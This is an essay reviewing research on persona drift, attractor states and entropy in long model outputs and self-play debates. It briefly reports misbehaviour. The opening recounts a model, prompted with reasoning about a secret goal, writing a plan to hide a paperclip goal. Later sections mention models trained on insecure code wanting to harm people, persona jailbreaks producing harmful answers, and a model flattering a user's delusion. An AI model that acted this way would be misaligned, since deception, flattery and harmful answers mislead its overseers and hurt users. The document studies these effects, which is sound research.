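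In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a one-line fragment about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, and then wrote a plan for keeping this hidden. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. The fragment described an AI with a secret goal, and the model filled in the best-known example from stories and arguments about AI takeover.

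### Why longer runs don't favour B

So far, the text has come from someone else. If the model samples from its own predictions, then on average its text can't change its estimate of the speaker. At the start, the model gives the marker a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the marker appears, the probability of B rises to 0.06/0.42 = 0.143. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.04/0.58 = 0.069. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is

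0.42 × 0.143 + 0.58 × 0.069 = 0.10

which is where it began. The same holds at every later turn, so the expected probability of B never moves. Individual runs do move, and if they are long enough they end near 0 or 1. So 10% of runs end as B and 90% as A, however long they last. The result is the same as if the program had drawn the character once, before the first word, and the text had gradually revealed the draw.

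An absorbing state behaves very differently. Suppose a conversation has a probability of 0.02 per turn of entering a state that it never leaves. After T turns, 1 − 0.98ᵀ of the runs are there:

| Turns | Average probability of B, fixed hidden character | Runs in the absorbing state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 30 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 200 | 10% | 98% |

Both columns are idealisations, but they show that a persona can settle firmly within each run without becoming more common across runs. If the hidden character is fixed, a persona that nearly all runs end in must have been very probable from the start. Explaining Claude Opus 4's spiritual conversations by inference alone therefore requires assuming that the bare set-up already made a speaker of that kind by far the most likely. This is conceivable because a character can have a typical course. The same person may be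 philosophical at turn 5 and mystical at turn 25.

### When the result fails

The result depends on sampling at temperature 1. At a lower temperature, the text no longer follows the model's predicted probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a marker with probability 0.42 never appears. Each turn without it lowers the probability of B, so every run ends as A. If B started at 0.6, the marker would have a probability of 0.52, and every run would end as B.

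Greedy decoding can also favour the less likely character. Suppose B opens every turn with the same phrase, while A chooses equally among ten phrases, one of which is B's. If B has a prior of 0.1, its phrase has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and each of the others has 0.09. Greedy decoding picks B's phrase, which raises the probability of B to 0.53 after one turn and 0.92 after two. It favours B because B puts all its probability on one phrase. In Pipis and colleagues' account of reasoning loops, the easy backward step is favoured for the same reason.

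A model may also treat copies as independent evidence. The tenth use of a character's catchphrase gives a reader much less information than the first, because by then the reader expects it. If the model counts every turn twice, a marker moves the log-odds by 0.81 instead of 0.405. A few chance markers early on can then fix the run on B, and the share of runs that end as B rises from 10% to about 20%.

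In self-play, the model reads its own text in the user's role, where it predicts the kind of text users write. Suppose it initially gives the marker a 42% chance of appearing in each turn, but its partner uses it in 60% of turns regardless. The log-odds of B then rise by an average of 0.081 per turn. They pass zero after about 27 turns and keep rising, so the evidence in every run eventually favors B. If the model also matches its partner's manner, its own persona will shift too.

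The speakers' characters may also change during the conversation. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* describes a conversation as a hidden Markov model, in which each speaker's hidden position changes every turn based on its current position and the other speaker's last message. If positions can move this way, the 10% limit no longer applies, and a run can drift into a state that few openings would have suggested. The evidence account is then hard to tell apart from the feedback account, because each reply changes the speaker that the next reply continues.

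### How example answers add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models add up evidence in roughly this way. They chose five personas that assistants rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The context held 0 to 128 of these questions, each answered as the persona would. They then asked a target question and recorded the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave the persona's answer. They repeated this with 100 random sets of examples for each length.

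The persona answered "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model that repeated the most common answer in the context would have been right about half the time. To do better, a model had to use the content of the statements.

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity to make the persona more or less likely. They predicted that steering would act like a change in the prior and that the examples would act as evidence:

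log-odds of the persona = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, a is its effect, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as in the marker calculation. If α is above 0, each further example adds less than the one before. With the marker calculation's numbers (b = −2.197, γ = 0.405 and no steering), the persona's answer becomes the more likely one at the 6th example if α is 0, and at the 30th if α is 0.5.

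The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona's answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size. The formula also fitted the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

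The close fit is good evidence that examples and steering add together as the theory requires, but weaker evidence that the model reasons like an ideal Bayesian. The formula has four adjustable numbers, and one of them, α, is there because earlier research found that models learn from examples more slowly than an ideal reader would. The formula also describes averages over many sets of examples, not single runs. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards chance.

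The main limitation for long runs is that the model wrote none of the example answers. The experiment shows how a model responds to evidence that someone else supplies, but not whether its own text changes its persona. α is still relevant to runaway growth. In these experiments, each further example added less than the one before, whereas double counting would make each one add more. The examples were ordinary questions rather than one answer repeated, so it is unknown whether exact copies would also add less each time.

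### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's character in its internal activity. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over its answers in each role, and separately over its ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant. A reply's position along this direction measures how assistant-like the reply is.

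This is also close to the direction along which the roles differed most, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary assistant was near one extreme.

The direction affects what models write even before post-training. Lu and colleagues had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete phrases such as "My job is to" while pushing their activity towards the assistant end. The completions more often described the speaker as a therapist, consultant or other helpful professional, and less often in spiritual or religious terms. This supports the idea that post-training picks out and refines a kind of speaker the model could already imitate. Pushing the post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma far in the other direction produced mystical, poetic prose. The researchers didn't test any Claude model as the assistant, so their results don't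 show whether the same direction is involved in Claude's spiritual conversations.

They then studied drift in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every pair of models. The assistant stayed within its usual range in coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of the three user models they talked to.

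| Messages that came before drift | Messages that kept the model in its usual role |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Well-defined tasks |
| Demanding descriptions of its inner experience | Technical questions |
| Asking for a particular author's voice | Editing and refining a text |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. That would count against the evidence account, which requires earlier text to have an effect as well.

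But the numbers don't quite establish that. A message about grief is also a sign of a therapy-like conversation, so it probably resembles the messages before it. Some of the 53% to 77% may therefore reflect the whole conversation, not just its last message. The position may also change too little between neighbouring replies for any message to predict the change well. A better test would put the same final message after different histories.

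### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues also tested whether moving away from the assistant end makes harmful behaviour more likely. They combined each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, then followed each opening with one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant end. We would expect this if the model continues as a specific character rather than simply losing its restraint. However, the instruction to play the role was still in the context at the second turn, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own first answer kept the role going.

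To stop the drift, the researchers used a method they call activation capping, which sets a limit on how far a model can move from the assistant end. At each chosen layer, they changed the internal activity h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1, τ is 2 and the position is −1. The minimum is then −3, so the rule adds three units along the axis and brings the position up to 2. Activity that is already above the limit doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the ordinary assistant's average position.

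They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, while the same questions without a persona got harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

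The researchers also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, Qwen had told a user with grandiose theories about AI consciousness that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In the replay, it gave measured answers and stopped encouraging the delusion. Capping also stopped models from encouraging distressed users to withdraw from other people.

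So the model's position on the axis helps to cause the behaviour. But capping can't show what moves the position, because it would work equally well whether the drift came from evidence, feedback or copying. The setting was also somewhat artificial, with simulated users and models well short of the strongest available.

### Copying under another name?

A sceptic could reply that "inference" is only a more abstract description of copying. Some attention heads complete loose patterns as well as exact ones. Given a new question, such a head might find a similar one earlier in the context and raise the probability of the answer that followed it. Bigelow and colleagues' contexts probably often included a similar question, since they contained 128 examples about a single trait. Such copying could produce a rising curve much like theirs without the model estimating who is speaking.

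Self-reinforcement in a verbatim loop also has a Bayesian description that gives the same numbers, so the mathematics can't settle whether the model's growing confidence is copying or inference. In one of Pipis and colleagues' mazes, one training walk in a thousand went back and forth forever. An ordinary walk jumps back with probability 0.3 and an endless one always does, so each return multiplies the odds that the walk is endless by 3.3. After six returns, the probability that it is endless rises from 0.001 to 0.58.

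The two accounts do differ over traits that the context never shows. Copying can only extend what is already there, whereas a model that infers who is speaking can also show other traits that such a speaker would have. *The Persona Selection Model* collects examples from training. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. Another model was trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

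The most convincing example changes what the training text implies about its author while keeping the text almost the same. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on that code doesn't make the model broadly harmful. Someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions, so the code no longer suggests a malicious author.

These examples all involve training, which changes the network itself, while a long context leaves it unchanged. Marks and colleagues connect the two by citing research on internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all strengthen the same patterns, so a shift during training may work much like a shift within a conversation. There is less direct evidence from contexts alone, and the paperclip answer, though a good example, is only one case.

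Some outputs don't fit any plausible speaker. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then retracted that answer. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with conflicting traits and did it badly. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any strange output can count as a bad performance. They also say they are unsure how completely the theory explains what assistants do.

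A fairer test would separate the amount of evidence from the number of repetitions. One context could contain ten copies of a revealing statement, and another could contain ten different statements that are each just as revealing. If the model is estimating who is speaking, the different statements should change its answers on unrelated subjects much more than the copies do. If the persona depends on repetition, the copies should change those answers at least as much. Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues made this comparison.

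## Does the range of likely outputs shrink as a text grows?

In a verbatim loop, a model gives almost all the probability to a single next token. If themes and personas settle through the same process, long texts should become more predictable too, even when no sentence repeats. Several groups have measured this, and found that entropy falls as the text grows in some experiments and rises in others.

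### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured predictability with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. For a text of n tokens it is

B = exp((H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n)

where H₁ is the entropy of the first token, H₂ is the average entropy of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a model chooses among 8 equally likely tokens, then 4, then 2, and then has only 1 option. It can write 8 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 64 texts. With the same number of options at all four steps, it would need the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, to reach the same total, so the branching factor is 2.8. The order makes no difference. A model with 1, 2, 4 and then 8 options also scores 2.8, although its text gets less predictable. To see a trend, one has to measure separate stretches of the text, and Yang and colleagues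 did this for every five tokens.

They sampled 50 outputs for each prompt at temperature 1, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. For short outputs, they computed the entropy at every step. For long ones, they averaged −ln p over the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation. At each step, −ln p equals the entropy on average, and over a long text the random differences cancel out. The estimates are still somewhat low, because 50 samples miss many of the rare texts with high entropy.

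In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training usually reduced the branching factor, the effective number of options per token, by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer the reduction could be tenfold, from about 12 options in a base model to 1.2 in its post-trained version. Even 1.2 options per token allow about 80 million different texts over 100 tokens.

A few words can produce much of this effect. When a large base model gave no next token a high probability, Yang and colleagues inserted one word from a small post-trained model. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. They infer that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that already exist in the base model. This fits the view that post-training selects a kind of speaker the base model could already imitate.

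### Narrowing within a text

The branching factor usually fell over the course of a single output, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the decline doesn't depend on a meaningful theme in the prompt.

To test whether the model's own text causes the decline, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that a model's own output narrows its later options. But random tokens make the context unintelligible, and any sensible text that followed might have made the continuation predictable again, even if the model hadn't written that text. A passage of the same length by a human writer would have been a better control.

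The range of likely next tokens probably shrinks in human text as well. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the average entropy of a model's predictions declines as it reads more of a text, and the next token becomes almost certain in a growing share of positions. A person halfway through an article can also better predict what comes next. Having more information about the text therefore explains some of the narrowing without any feedback.

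Surprising news can widen the range of likely outputs again. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a plan and a message about what had just happened. In one case, a warehouse robot learned either that its parcel was stable or that a cart was blocking its corridor. Bad news raised the branching factor of the next step compared with news that the plan was working. The effect was smallest, and sometimes close to zero, in the most heavily post-trained models.

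They also took exam answers by an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, cut them at the 25th or the 200th token, and sampled new continuations. Accuracy dropped substantially at both points. They conclude that the model's output was already set on one path and that branching off late lowers accuracy.

The drop is puzzling, however. If the same sampling method produces both the opening and the continuation, then

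P(opening) × P(continuation | opening) = P(whole answer)

and the patched answers should be exactly as good, on average, as ordinary ones. Something else in the procedure must have made the difference, possibly the way the researchers combined the answers. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes a similar experiment scored by majority vote, in which early branching did better than late branching. That would make sense, because answers with the same first 200 tokens also share any mistakes in them, so the votes can't correct each other. On this reading, the opening had already decided much of the answer, but changing course late did no harm in itself.

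### Entropy that grows

Six years earlier, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had instead found that the range of likely next words grew as models generated longer texts. On real web text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7, so it was in effect choosing among about 24 equally likely words. In its own long outputs, perplexity rose to 61.2. It also rose for three other models of the time.

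Their explanation is that errors build up. During training, a model always reads human text. When it writes, it reads its own output, and any odd choice makes the context less like anything it has learned from. Braverman and colleagues proved that small errors leave a lot of room for this. For a slightly smoothed version of the model, the gap between its entropy on its own text and its log loss on human text (the average of −ln p for the words people actually wrote) is at most

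√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

where ε is the model's average error per word, T is the length of the text and M is the size of the vocabulary. With an error of only 0.001, a text of 500 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 10.8. This is also the highest entropy a vocabulary of that size allows, so the theorem rules out nothing. It doesn't say which way the entropy will move either. That had to come from measurement.

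In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the measurement on base models with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They call a model calibrated if its entropy on its own text equals its log loss on human text. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, stories or programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the continuations grew longer, log loss on the human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while entropy on the models' own text kept rising. On articles and stories, calibration worsened about as fast in large models as in small ones.

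To explain this, Cao and colleagues use a toy model that writes normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. From then on, it samples from a "derailed" distribution with high entropy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of derailing is 0.001 per token and the entropy is 2 before derailment and 5 after. The average entropy across runs is then about 2.3 after 100 tokens and 3.9 after 1,000. Derailment is an absorbing state in this model, but its output is much less predictable than a loop's.

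The toy model also suggests why size helps so little. If word frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the chance of producing such a rare token shrinks with the amount of training data m as

m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data roughly halves the chance. For stories, α is about 1.1, and the same increase reduces it by only a fifth. This matches the measurements fairly well, since larger models did derail less on code.

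### How entropy can both rise and fall

Both groups tested Llama 3 70B as a base model at temperature 1, so neither the model nor the temperature explains the disagreement. One important difference is that Cao and colleagues sampled from the whole token distribution, while Yang and colleagues removed the least likely tenth.

Nucleus sampling lowers the measured entropy and also prevents the errors that would make it grow. Suppose three tokens have a probability of 0.3 each, and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1. The full distribution has about 9 effective options, but only 3 remain after nucleus sampling removes the tail. Without the cut, the model will almost certainly pick at least one of the 10,000 unlikely tokens within 100 such steps, which could derail it.

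In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) used a different cut-off, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens. In their base models, entropy per token fell as the text grew. In post-trained models, it started lower but stayed steadier. Their findings held when they computed entropy over the 5,000 most probable tokens, so the measurement cut-off can't fully explain them.

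Averages can also mislead when texts end at different times. Suppose half the texts have an entropy of 3 per token and stop after 100 tokens, while the other half have an entropy of 1 and continue. The average over unfinished texts drops from 2 to 1 after token 100, although no text has become more predictable. Cheng and colleagues averaged over unfinished texts, and in most of their comparisons the base models' longer outputs had lower entropy. Part of the decline they found may therefore have occurred because higher-entropy texts ended sooner.

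The result also depends on whether the average weights every text or every token equally. If one text has 10 tokens with an entropy of 2, and another has 990 tokens with an entropy of 0.5, averaging by text gives 3.5 effective options and averaging by token gives 1.7. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues got 5.3 when averaging by text and 3.6 when averaging by token.

Even with the same method, the range of likely outputs can grow in some models and shrink in others. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) had several models continue novels from different points. When given more of the novel, two Qwen3.5 models showed higher entropy, Llama 3.1 8B showed lower entropy, and two other models gave mixed results. In one of the Qwen3.5 models, entropy rose from 1.16 to 1.70, equivalent to an increase from about 3 effective options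 to more than 5.

| Study | Text and decoding | Entropy as the text grows |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Own text of early base models | Rises |
| Cao and colleagues | Own text of base models, whole distribution | Rises |
| Yang and colleagues | Own text, most probable 90% | Usually falls |
| Cheng and colleagues | Own text, 100 most probable tokens | Falls in base models, steadier after post-training |
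| *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* | Continuations of ever longer parts of novels | Depends on the model |

Post-training and lower temperatures both reduce entropy. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of the largest instruction-tuned models was too low relative to their log loss on human text. People mostly use post-trained models, often with some of the least likely tokens excluded from sampling, so growing incoherence is less of a danger than it was with GPT-2. But there is no general law that a model's options must shrink as it writes.

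### Collapse to fewer dimensions

Entropy per token does not capture the order in which easy and hard predictions occur in a text. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) use a measure from the study of chaotic systems that takes the whole sequence of predictions into account.

1. At every position in a text, they record the logarithm of the probability of each possible next token. This gives one long list of numbers per position.
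2. They compute the distance between the lists for every pair of positions, and find the share S(ε) of pairs that are closer than some distance ε.
3. They look at how quickly this share falls as ε gets smaller. The correlation dimension is the d for which S(ε) is proportional to ε^d.

If halving ε leaves a quarter of the pairs, the dimension d is 2, as for points scattered on a sheet of paper. Measured with well-trained models, ordinary prose has a dimension of about 6.5, so halving ε leaves only about one pair in 90. Two positions are close when the model expects much the same thing to come next. Cutting the text between them would then have little effect on what follows, which is why a text that keeps repeating itself has a low dimension.

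Explicitly repetitive patterns averaged 1.83. To test less obvious failures, Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o answer twenty questions badly on purpose, and measured the answers with another model, Falcon3-10B:

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.8 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.3 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.2 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.2 |

The incoherent answers were harder to predict than normal ones but had a lower dimension. So a text can lose structure while its entropy rises, and the derailed texts that Cao and colleagues describe could be examples of this. The dimension also depends little on spelling. When the researchers rewrote Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, a count of repeated word pairs changed by about 30%, but the dimension changed by under 6%.

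Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse onto an attractor with fewer dimensions. Their experiments support the lower dimension much better than the rest of that description. In one test, GPT-4o wrote the bad answers on request, so no model collapsed while writing them. In another, models had to continue a list of random names, and the dimension dropped in the weaker ones. But the researchers didn't disturb any collapsed text to see whether it would recover or return to the collapsed state, so they haven't shown that this state is an attractor.

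### Three things called narrowing

Researchers use the same language for three different changes: a model may have fewer likely next tokens as a text goes on, its answers may be more similar when it is given the same prompt many times, or a conversation may return to fewer themes.

| Kind of narrowing | Who measured it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer likely next tokens within a text | Braverman, Cao, Yang, Cheng and their colleagues | Entropy per token |
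| Less variety between texts from one prompt | Cheng and colleagues, and in part Yang and colleagues | Distance between embeddings; spread of exam scores |
| Fewer themes across a conversation | None of these groups | – |

Correlation dimension doesn't fit neatly into the table, but it is closest to the first kind because it shows how often similar predictions recur within one text.

One of the first two kinds can be large while the other is small. Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large" with equal probability and continues the same way after either. It has two options at that step, but both texts mean the same thing. Now suppose it picks one token 99% of the time and otherwise picks a token that leads to a completely different story. The branching factor at that step is only 1.06, yet the two possible texts have little in common.

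In practice, models with the same branching factor can differ in how much their accuracy varies. Yang and colleagues tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on science questions at temperature 0.6. Both had a branching factor of 1.23, but when the researchers scored single answers repeatedly, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 27.1 for the small model and 14.3 for the large one. Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this spread, which is an overstatement given the results for these two models.

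Cheng and colleagues found that prompts that gave higher entropy per token also gave texts with more varied meanings, and that the relation was almost three times as steep in post-trained models. Post-trained models have fewer options per token, but those options make more difference to the meaning. Their texts are also often longer. When Gemma 3 12B wrote stories, post-training cut the branching factor by 75% but raised the total entropy of a story by 29%.

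### How a theme can settle while the wording stays open

The theme of a text contributes very little to its entropy. If the text determines the theme, its total entropy splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(theme) + H(text | theme)

A model's output can lose all variety of theme while barely changing its entropy. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens with a branching factor of 3, and the text can have any of four equally likely themes. The total entropy is 500 × ln 3, or about 549, of which the choice of theme accounts for ln 4, or about 1.4. If the model now always picks the same theme but is otherwise just as varied, the branching factor drops only from 3 to 2.99.

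The same calculation limits what the evidence account can explain. Learning which of four personas is speaking can reduce the total entropy of a text of any length by at most 1.4 nats. If the branching factor fell from 3 to 2 for 500 tokens, the reduction would be about 203 nats. Identifying one of a few personas can't explain a decline that large, which would have to come from many details of the text.

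So a rise or fall in entropy is only weak evidence about whether a persona has settled. A verbatim loop does lower entropy, because it leaves almost no choice at each token. The prediction that long texts should lose entropy therefore follows only if feedback acts on the wording. If it acts on themes, a conversation could settle completely with no measurable loss of entropy.

Some themes bring a narrow vocabulary. In Claude Opus 4's self-play conversations, which often ended in a few emojis or nearly empty messages, entropy per token probably fell. But an agent that pursues one goal through new files and error messages could stay as unpredictable in its wording as at the start. To detect narrowing in such a run, researchers would have to label or embed whole turns and measure how varied they are. Measuring how well the transcript compresses can also help, although compression depends on repeated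 wording too.

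## Does the model or the opening decide where a conversation ends up?

A verbatim loop can form around almost any sentence. Xu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found that even random strings reinforce themselves, so a loop's content should depend mostly on the text before it. But an end state that comes from a model's training should recur whatever the opening topic. Perez, Kovac and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, suggest that small biases could build up into such end states as text passes from model to model, much as Alexander proposed. Varying the opening and the model separately should show which one the ending depends on.

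### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping chose topics that ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. Every debate on a topic began with the same neutral remark, and the system prompt gave one side reasons to support the proposal and the other side reasons to oppose it. Self-play results cover eight models. (Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only 10 turns, to save money.)

Subtracting each topic's average embedding means that two replies about the death penalty don't count as similar just because both mention executions. For each model A, Ko and Geiping took the final reply on every topic and measured the spread W(A), the average squared distance of these replies from their centre. Their basin separation score is

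S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

where d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final reply of A and a final reply of B, and B is the model for which this is smallest. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the nearest other region is farther away than the model's own spread.

Unfortunately, the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points always splits into three parts:

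d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

where D is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something that is never negative. Two models whose final replies were scattered in exactly the same way around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

The same figures allow a better test, because one can solve them for D²:

| Model | Separation score | Spread of final replies, W | Squared distance to nearest model's centre, D² | Final spread divided by spread at turn 1 |
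|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 0.300 | 0.321 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.143 | 0.078 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 0.574 | 0.410 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.384 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.312 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.115 | 1.51 |

Nemotron's nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash. If both models' final replies came from the same distribution, the squared distance between the centres of two sets of 20 replies (D²) would be about (0.375 + 0.072)/20, or 0.022, by chance. The actual D² is 0.115, about five times as large. For the other models, it is roughly five to 17 times the value expected by chance. So the models end in different places on average, but individual endings still vary a lot. Nemotron's final replies are typically farther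 from Nemotron's centre than Gemini Flash's centre is.

### Are these attractors?

An attractor should bring different starting points together. The last column of the table suggests that this happened in only three models. In the other five, the final replies on different topics were more scattered than those at turn 1. This comparison is a little odd, because six of the models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, which is presumably the opening remark the researchers wrote.

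Ko and Geiping also claim that the end regions depend more on the model than on the topic. They tested this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when items lie closer to their own group than to the others. The score was 0.07 when they grouped the final replies by model, which is evidence of a weak grouping, and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The topic score means little because they had already subtracted the topic averages, which removed most of the differences between topics. A fair comparison would use the original embeddings.

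The debates without assigned sides are more convincing evidence, as are the selected debates repeated with three random seeds. A second embedding model gave similar results.

None of these checks disturbed a settled conversation to see whether it would return. Debates between different models come closest, since the partner pushes a model away from where it would otherwise end up, but the partner keeps pushing throughout the debate. Replacing the partner with a second copy of the model halfway through could have shown whether the conversation went back to that model's usual region. The separate regions are real, though they overlap, and nobody has shown that they are attractors in the usual sense.

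### How far a partner can move a model

In mixed debates, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner. Let s_A and s_B be where the two models end in self-play on some topic, and m be where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

α is 0 if A ends where it always does and 1 if it ends where its partner does in self-play. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least toward its partners, with an average α of 0.27, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.36 and GPT-4o mini at 0.44. Grok 4.1, Gemini Flash and Nemotron were between 0.52 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano moved farthest, at 0.67, but it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

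When two models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. The two GPT models' replies were 68% closer, whereas those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly farther apart. Partners therefore have a large influence, often a one-sided one. Qwen 3.5 influenced Grok 4.1 more than Grok influenced it in both sets of debates between them.

Some of this pull would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from its partner's, another debate would probably end nearer, whoever the model was talking to. This effect is largest for models whose endings vary a lot from run to run. Ko and Geiping estimated a baseline for sideways movement, away from the line between the two models, and found that ordinary variation accounts for most of it (0.75 out of 0.82), but they did not estimate one for the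 pull itself. Claude Haiku's resistance is probably real, because its endings were widely scattered and it still moved the least toward its partners. Gemini Flash's movement is also hard to explain by chance, because it had the least scattered endings and still moved more than halfway.

### A trait that survives a change of setting

To find out what the regions correspond to, Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and comments on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku scored highest for comments on the conversation, with 0.33 in self-play, while the next model scored 0.12. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku began to ask whether the two sides had really tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Its partner, Gemini Flash Lite, then began to do the same.

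A model judge can be wrong, and one set of debates could be unusual. But *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a similar result from a very different setting. Anthropic connected two copies of a model for 30 turns with an open-ended instruction and no topic, 200 times per model:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
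| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up discussing the conversation itself both when it had a topic to argue about and when it had none. Because those openings had little in common, this is the best evidence so far that a theme can come from the model. The other rows also support this, since every model got the same instructions but the topics differed.

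Even the favourite topic usually accounted for half of the conversations or fewer, so it was far from inevitable. (The figure for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than the 90–100% of conversations that Anthropic had earlier reported as turning to consciousness, presumably because the summary counts only the main topic of each conversation.)

Some tendencies in the debates were shared across models. Between the first and last three turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. But not every initial tendency grew. When the models had no assigned side, their opinions settled at different levels on a five-point scale, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku slightly opposed. They did not keep moving towards the ends of the scale, as they would have if feedback had amplified every bias.

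### Free conversations between copies

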